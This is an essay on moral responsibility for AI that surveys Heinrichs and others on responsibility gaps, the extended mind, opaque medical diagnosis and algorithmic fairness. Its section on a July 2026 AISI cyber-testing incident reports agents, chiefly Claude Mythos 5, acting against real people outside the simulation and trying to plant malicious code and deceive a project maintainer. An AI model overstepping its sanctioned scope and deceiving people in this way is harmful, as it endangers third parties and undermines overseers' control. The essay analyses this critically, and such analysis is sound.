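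That doesn't cover cases where the parents watched her properly and she still hurt someone badly. People accept such cases partly because the world needs children, but an army doesn't need half-grown agents, so much of Sparrow's comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers still holds.

### A test that reached real people

Heinrichs's argument covers only support systems, and he counted the language models of 2022 among them. Four years later, developers run such models as agents that work through long tasks alone. If the argument doesn't cover these agents, it has little bearing on the systems that now worry people most. Heinrichs wrote before these agents existed, so applying his questions to them means extrapolating.

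An incident in July 2026 provides a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could attack a simulated computer network. AISI reported that in ten of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the simulation (*Incident Report*, 2026). It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

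Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI had not expected behaviour of this extent or severity. Asking who owed what to whom is more informative than simply declaring a responsibility gap on those grounds.

AISI had a duty not to expose outsiders to its experiment. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, both of which are common in such tests. It admits that it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and in some runs a faulty set-up made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the rules. These are decisions and omissions by people, and at least mild blame for some of them seems fair.

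AISI also owed the people affected an account of what happened. It ended the runs within an hour of the alarm and informed GitHub, which hosts the software project. It contacted others who were affected, published its findings, and is planning an outside review. Since AISI found no harm, there is little to compensate, but the maintainer could reasonably expect an apology.

Anthropic may have owed AISI a warning if, before AISI began its runs, it knew of three other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company reported these incidents on 30 July, and that a misconfigured test environment run by another organisation had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic has since examined the AISI case too, and its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*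 (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The Record reported that the recent incidents had raised questions about liability and standards of disclosure, which are also questions about what companies and institutes must do.

That leaves the model itself. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied it in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

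A person who does what they admit is wrong is a clear candidate for blame, so the mismatch between what Mythos 5 said about harm and what it did doesn't by itself show that its words were empty or that it can't act for reasons. Heinrichs's test is whether a being can change its conduct for reasons, and these findings don't settle whether Mythos 5 can. It may have grasped a reason against attacking and ignored it, or it may only have learned to say the right thing about harm. Unless researchers can tell which, there is little basis for blaming it.

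The best reply for Heinrichs is that people's duties hardly depend on how we classify the model. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and this would be true for a tool, a partly developed agent or a full one. The reply works because an institute was running the test. It would help less with an agent that nobody was running any more.

### Keeping the word

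Several philosophers accept much of this analysis but keep the word "responsibility". In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates such a gap. He distinguishes attributability, answerability and accountability, roughly as Heinrichs does, but thinks people can hold an AI system to account by imposing sanctions and correcting its behaviour through reinforcement learning. On his view, Anthropic would be holding Mythos 5 to account if it retrained the model to stop attacking outsiders. Heinrichs would call this conditioning, since the model needn't understand why the attacks were wrong. Heinrichs's view seems stronger, because Tigard's usage makes it hard to distinguish holding a machine to account from repairing it.

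Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, come closer to Heinrichs. They start from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and separate four senses of "responsible": causing something, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. They apply these to a fatal collision between an autonomous ship and a crewed one, where salt had degraded the sensors and several people's omissions contributed. They hold that AI systems can't be morally or legally responsible, and warn that talk of handing moral duties over to machines helps people avoid their own. They also worry that the person supervising a system will be made a scapegoat, because that person is often the nearest human cause of an accident, even though being a cause is not enough for blame.

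NHS England advises people who investigate patient safety incidents not to write "cause", because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues object that nobody can understand how a patient came to harm without talking about causes, so investigators should instead make clear that a cause need not be at fault. One could likewise keep "responsibility" and clarify what it means. Heinrichs could reply that "cause" names one relation and "responsibility" several, so ethicists lose nothing by dropping "responsibility". But he recommends dropping it "at least in ethical theorising", while Porter and colleagues write for policymakers and engineers, who will go on using it whatever philosophers decide. The two positions are compatible if Heinrichs's applies only to ethical theory and Porter and colleagues' only to policy and engineering.

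Himmelreich and Köhler want to redesign the concept of responsibility. They set aside whether gaps exist, because the answer depends on how one defines "responsibility" and "control", which they think is partly up to the people who use the words. They ask what purposes the concept serves, such as giving people what they deserve, keeping a moral ledger or creating incentives. A version that avoids gaps would be an improvement if it served the most important of these purposes at least as well. They explicitly leave open whether one could state the problem without the word "responsibility", the possibility Heinrichs explores. Their list of purposes may support his case, because blame is suited to giving people what they deserve and liability to creating incentives. It isn't obvious that one redesigned concept should do both.

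Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, keeps the concept of responsibility unchanged and splits the concept of a gap in two. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A control misalignment occurs when control isn't distributed as it should be. Both concepts cover something Heinrichs misses. He argues that his questions have answers, but an answer can exist without anyone being able to find it. If the official in the bombing case had shredded the manufacturer's warning, someone would still be to blame, but the relatives might never learn who. The commander was also in a bad position before the aircraft hurt anyone, because she was supposed to prevent war crimes but didn't know about the defect that made one likely.

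### What remains after every precaution

One of Heinrichs's nine questions was whether the officer should feel regret. He returned to regret in a paper with Ergin Aslan about research that other people misuse. *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results* (2025) starts from the fact that institutions usually spread the duty to predict and prevent misuse over many people and bodies, including ethics committees. Some committees hand part of that duty back to researchers by asking them to assess the risks or plan how to reduce them. Researchers may find this unsatisfactory, but committees and funders can answer that researchers are the best source of information most committees have, and that the request ensures researchers at least try to take responsibility.

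Misuse can still happen even if everyone carries out these duties with due diligence. Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan conclude that the only backward-looking responsibility left in that case is to show agent regret. The idea comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose example is a driver who accidentally kills a child who suddenly runs into the street. The driver did nothing wrong, but should feel something about the death that a bystander need not, because the driver's car killed the child. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* describes this as sorrow and compunction despite blamelessness. It also discusses moral injury, a damaging condition related to agent regret that affects 12 to 18 per cent of returning American troops and can involve guilt, shame and self-condemnation. So it matters that Heinrichs asked separately whether the officer should feel regret and whether she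 should blame herself. In the version of the bombing where everyone was careful, she should feel regret but not blame herself, though that may be hard.

The conclusion about research is hard to apply to AI. In his earlier article, Heinrichs accepted that people can be liable even after doing everything they were obliged to do, so regret might not be enough from a weapon's manufacturer. When someone misuses research, there is also usually someone to punish. If a poisoner uses a chemist's published results, the victim's family can demand that a court punish the poisoner, and the chemist's regret comes on top of that. But if the aircraft is only a tool and everyone took proper care, the relatives of the bombed soldiers can ask for an explanation, compensation and regret, but not for anyone's punishment.

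## AI inside a person's thinking and in a doctor's diagnosis

Heinrichs's 2022 article relies on a clear distinction between people and their tools. Herbert, the human resources manager, is separate from the program that ranks his applicants, so April can ask him why he relied on it. In an earlier chapter, Heinrichs examined a theory that makes this distinction much harder to draw because it counts some tools as parts of their users' minds.

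### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis in 1998. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024) retell their main example in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*. Otto has mild dementia and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he reads in his notebook that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Someone who remembers the address believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even when not thinking about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, and that his notebook is part of his mind, because it guides his actions in much the same way as memory guides other people's.

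On the extended mind view, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he depends on it, always has it to hand and accepts what he reads in it without checking. Not every useful object meets these conditions. Defenders of a rival view, embedded cognition, reply that even a tool like this only influences thinking, which still happens inside the head.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Extended Minds*, Heinrichs (2020) uses six measures of how closely a tool fits into a person's thinking. Reliability is how well the tool does its job in varying circumstances, and durability is how long and how regularly the person uses it. Trust concerns the user's attitude to what the tool contributes. A tool has procedural transparency if it is so easy to use that the user stops noticing it, as a fluent typist stops noticing the keyboard. Individualisation is how far the user can tailor the tool to their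 needs and habits, and transformation is how much the tool changes the way they think.

An AI assistant that adapts to its user could do better than a notebook on several of these criteria. But none of the criteria requires the user to understand the tool. A program can feel effortless to use even when nobody knows how it reaches its results, and a user can trust it without good reason.

### One mind and several parties

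Heinrichs finds a clash between the extended mind thesis and what he calls atomism, the view that the behaviour of individuals is what we should explain and evaluate. Many theories of the extended mind combine the two by enlarging the individual to include a tool such as a notebook, then judging the individual as before. Heinrichs argues that this combination has counterintuitive results. AI makes them easy to see, but they were already implicit in the theory, so he regards this as a rare case of a new technology casting doubt on a philosophical position.

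The chapter's subtitle names two problems, "intrapersonal diffusion of responsibility" and "legal multiple personality". Diffusion of responsibility usually happens in groups, where each member feels less responsible because others are involved. The intrapersonal kind presumably happens within one person. It could arise in an example from Clowes and colleagues, in which Janet, a recruitment consultant, relies on an AI system so heavily that it meets the criteria for being part of her mind, and the system turns out to discriminate. If the system is only a tool, Clowes and colleagues think attention falls on its developer. If it is part of her mind, Janet seems responsible, since people normally answer for the results of their own thinking. But someone else built the part that went wrong, so responsibility for one person's decision would have to be spread over several parties.

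"Legal multiple personality" probably refers to what would happen if the law also treated such a system as a person. Susanne Beck's proposal to make robots legal persons would allow this, and *Artificial Intelligence in Extended Minds* mentions that Saudi Arabia has already granted citizenship to a robot, Sophia. If Janet's system had legal standing, her mind would contain two legal persons, and a rejected applicant might sue one but not the other.

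These results are strange, but they don't refute the extended mind thesis. A defender could give up atomism, or deny that a person is responsible for something just because it is part of her mind. We don't blame a woman for what she does during an epileptic seizure, even though the seizure starts in her brain. And if Janet's system is only a tool, she still chose to use an opaque program on real applicants, so we shouldn't look only at the developer. Heinrichs's later method handles the case better than either theory of the mind, because it relies on what Janet knew, what she checked and what the developer told her, all of which we can establish without deciding where her mind ends.

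### Tools that make thinking worse

Otto's notebook and most of the other early examples in this debate are harmless. In his introduction to Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich's *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, Heinrichs suggests that such examples led philosophers to see tools for thinking as mostly beneficial, and encouraged them to picture an independent person choosing tools for purposes they already have. More recent writers discuss "hostile scaffolds", outside supports for thinking that work against the person who depends on them.

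Heinrichs's own chapter in that volume, "Narrows, Detours, and Dead Ends", argues that many tools should stay at the edge of a person's thinking. He names three ways deep integration can do harm and expects further research to add to the list. The labels suggest tools that limit what people consider, send them on a longer route or leave them stuck. Janet's system would be less dangerous if she consulted it after reading the applications than if it chose which ones she read.

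A standard worry about the extended mind thesis is that it makes every tool for thinking morally important and so erases useful distinctions, such as the one between a phone and a brain implant. Heinrichs replies that two things can both matter morally and still differ. Fitting an implant requires surgery, for instance. Makers of external devices often stop supporting old models without seriously wronging anyone, but when some makers of brain implants did the same, their patients were left much worse off than users of external devices.

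Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, go further and argue that a tool can change whether someone is a morally responsible agent. On the account they adopt, a morally responsible agent can choose freely, use moral reasons to decide what to do, and act on that decision. Their examples involve hypothetical devices. Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often doesn't notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet that detects emotions from faces and voices lets him take those emotions into account, and he becomes responsible for his behaviour in situations where he wasn't before. Reko starts using an assistant to plan his busy days, and it gradually takes over until his choices are no longer his own.

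Telakivi and colleagues observe that people tend to count Riku's helmet as part of him but see Reko's assistant as an external obstacle. They defend treating the two differently, arguing that whatever supplies the abilities a moral agent needs belongs to the agent. That seems reasonable, but applying it requires first finding out whether Reko controls his choices, and once that is known, the boundary matters little. Riku's case also suits Heinrichs's practice of considering moral relations one at a time. Riku could deserve blame for ignoring a friend's distress with the helmet on, and if the battery had died, he might still owe the friend an apology.

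### A diagnosis that nobody can defend

In another chapter of *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, Marco Stier describes a dilemma for doctors. If they refuse to use AI, their patients may not get the best care, but if they use it, it may become impossible to say who is responsible for mistakes. Stier treats the doctor and the program as a single extended thinker, but concludes that a responsibility gap remains and doubts that anyone can close it.

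Bert Heinrichs and Simon Eickhoff, in *Your evidence?* (2020), treat the doctor and the program as separate. They consider a patient who asks for the grounds for a diagnosis. If the doctor can only reply that the computer indicated it, the patient can ask how the computer knows, and the doctor may have no answer except that it just does.

The obstacle is opacity. The patient wants to know which facts about them led to the result. The doctor also needs to know which features the program uses in general and how it weighs them, so that she can compare its output with her other evidence. Programs that are easy to understand tend to be less accurate, while deep neural networks are often the most accurate and the hardest to understand. Bert Heinrichs and Eickhoff add that this trade-off holds only when there is enough training data. Medical researchers often have data on too few patients, and simpler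 methods then do well, so a good diagnosis doesn't always require an opaque program.

Suppose a program indicates that a patient has a high risk of Parkinson's disease. The doctor also has brain scans, laboratory results and the patient's history, and she can see how these relate to each other but not how the program's warning relates to any of them. Bert Heinrichs and Eickhoff describe this as knowledge without understanding, since understanding something involves knowing how the facts about it are connected. The doctor may have good reason to believe the warning because the program has usually been right. But if all the other evidence counts against it, she can't determine which to believe from the program's record alone.

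Opacity may also undermine patients' rights to information. A passage in the EU's data protection regulation says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of certain automated decisions and challenge them, though legal scholars dispute whether this amounts to a right. The passage concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not cover a diagnosis a doctor has reviewed. Bert Heinrichs and Eickhoff use it mainly as evidence that people care about explanations. They accept that many patients don't want the details of a blood test, but think even those patients would be disturbed to learn that their doctor had no idea how it worked or why it mattered.

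The same difficulty arises when a diagnosis is wrong. Normally the doctor reviews her evidence and other experts judge it. If she missed something obvious, she was grossly negligent, but if no expert would have noticed what she missed, they will probably clear her. But if she followed an opaque program, it contains no evidence that anyone can review in this way. Bert Heinrichs and Eickhoff conclude that people can no longer assign responsibility, at least in the conventional way.

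Bert Heinrichs and Eickhoff draw their explanation from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On his account, to assert something is to offer it as a basis for further reasoning and to commit to defending it if asked. A program's output looks like an assertion, but the program can't defend it, and neither can the doctor or the programmer. Bert Heinrichs and Eickhoff call such a claim an "inferential vagrant".

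They think doctors should keep using these programs but treat the results like laboratory tests, as one piece of evidence among others. For brain scans, they imagine a sheet listing the probability of several disorders and the program's accuracy for each. They also want regulators to require some degree of explainability before approving a medical program, though they admit it will be hard to say how much. They call for studies of how much opacity people accept and whether that depends on the stakes, and suggest comparing reactions to programs with reactions to experts' intuitions, which can be just as opaque.

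In 2020 they thought that programs that could explain individual diagnoses in plain language were a long way off. Language models now write such explanations easily, though not always accurately.

### When a cause is also evidence

Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs also ties responsibility to giving and asking for reasons, but he holds that a trace of a program's workings can't justify anything. A difference between diagnosis and hiring brings his position closer to his colleague's hopes for explainable AI, though the two seem to conflict.

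A list of the features that lowered April's score couldn't justify her rejection. But a patient with a suspicious mole wants to know whether it is cancer. If a trace shows that the program reacted to the mole's irregular border, a doctor can also cite that border as evidence. If the program reacted to the type of camera, the doctor has a reason to ignore its result. The trace shows only what caused the result, but the doctor can judge whether that cause is a good reason for it and then defend the diagnosis as her own.

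The two views differ more over what follows when there is no trace. Bert Heinrichs and Eickhoff say that nobody can take responsibility for the program's claim, which comes close to saying there is a responsibility gap. Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs would ask about the doctor's decision to rely on that claim, and she can give reasons for her decision even if she can't inspect how the program works.

Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, shows how those reasons might satisfy a doctor's obligation to explain a harm. A doctor uses a program that fails to detect an early skin cancer, which becomes untreatable. Giubilini draws on the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who holds that people owe an explanation for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to prevent it, even when they aren't to blame. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected to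 be there owes no explanation, because people have no general obligation to guard against breaking vases. Doctors do have an obligation to protect their patients, so this doctor must explain herself. She might say that the program detects skin cancer better than she does, so using it was in the patient's interest. If the patient, the professional body and the courts accept that, she has met her obligation and nobody needs to punish her.

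Giubilini doesn't decide whether medical AI creates responsibility gaps. On this analysis, people who deny that it does must be thinking of the duty to explain, while people who say it does must think that doctors owe patients more than the most accurate tool available. The second group might have in mind a guaranteed minimum standard of diagnosis, which could require more time and money than any one doctor controls. This analysis fits Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs's approach well because it turns the dispute over the word into a dispute about duties.

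Giubilini's claim that the doctor's decision to use the program causes the harm needs more support. If the doctor would have missed the cancer without the program too, using it made no difference, and it is hard to see how her decision caused the harm. It would be simpler to say that she owes an explanation because the patient was in her care.

The doctor's answer also works less well when her own examination contradicted the program. The program's record explains why she used it, but not why she believed it about this patient. That was the case that worried Bert Heinrichs and Eickhoff. Giubilini notes a common reply, that much of medicine is opaque even without AI and people still hold doctors responsible. This is true, but a doctor with a hunch can at least look for supporting evidence or give up the hunch when a colleague objects.

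### Fair rules with unfair results

A doctor can question one diagnosis but may never notice that a program treats a whole group of patients worse. Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs takes up this problem in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (2023), which cites his colleague's paper with Eickhoff on the risk of automating too much clinical work.

Heinrichs criticizes an influential account of fair healthcare by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. Since reasonable people disagree about who should get scarce treatment, Daniels and Sabin set out conditions for a fair procedure. Institutions must publish their decisions and the reasons for them, allow people to challenge them, and make sure someone enforces the rules. The reasons must also be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Heinrichs objects to this last condition because a procedure can leave out an irrelevant fact, such as ethnicity, and still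 produce the same results as if it had used it.

This can happen without any AI. An American policy for allocating kidneys aimed to gain as many years of healthy life as possible from each organ. A transplanted kidney lasts longer if its tissue closely matches the patient's. Because most donors were white, patients of colour received fewer kidneys, although nobody considered their ethnicity. A reformed policy gave matching less weight, which improved these patients' chances of receiving a kidney but somewhat reduced the total health benefit.

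The effect is harder to spot in learning algorithms. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that selected high-risk patients for extra care. It predicted how much care patients would need from what their care had cost in the past. But people who need care don't always get it, so past cost is a poor proxy for need. Among patients with the same past costs, people of colour were significantly sicker than white people. When Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' health instead of their costs, many more people of colour qualified for extra care.

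Heinrichs argues that people usually treat an algorithm like a hammer, deciding what is fair and then building a tool to carry it out. He proposes also using algorithms as measuring tapes, to find out how a rule would affect different groups before anyone adopts it. His example is NarxCare, an American program that estimates patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. The estimate is based on how many doctors and pharmacies they visit, how they pay, how far they travel, and whether they have a history of crime or sexual trauma. Doctors began to consult it when prescribing painkillers, which made it harder for people who live far from specialists or lack insurance to get treatment. Heinrichs suggests that the same program, perhaps with changes, could have been used to identify the people who struggle most to obtain medicine.

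Researchers have also built tools specifically for measuring fairness. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues estimate what a person would have to do to reverse an algorithm's decision and how much effort that would take. They count a decision as fair to someone if the effort would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Heinrichs sees this as a way to quantify the right to challenge decisions, which Daniels and Sabin require.

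Measurements can't settle what is fair. COMPAS, a program that helps American judges decide on parole, was equally accurate for people of different ethnic backgrounds. Yet among people who did not reoffend, people of colour were twice as likely as white people to have been wrongly labelled high-risk. Someone has to decide which of these comparisons matters more. Heinrichs accepts this, and admits that measuring tools can also be biased, because the people who choose what to measure may not represent those they are measuring. So he thinks the affected groups should help design the tools.

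Heinrichs probably gives algorithms too much credit when he says that, without the program Obermeyer studied, people would probably never have identified the injustices behind its results. His own kidney example shows that people can find such effects without machine learning. The program gave Obermeyer and colleagues a pattern to check, but they needed separate information about patients' health to see that it was unfair, because cost data alone would have hidden the problem.

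The more important claim is that failing to use such measurements when they are available would be negligent. That gives hospitals a duty to check how a program affects different groups. A hospital might have had a good excuse for buying a cost-based program before anyone knew about the flaw. Its excuse would be much weaker if it bought a similar program now without checking it, even if none of its doctors or engineers meant to treat anyone differently.
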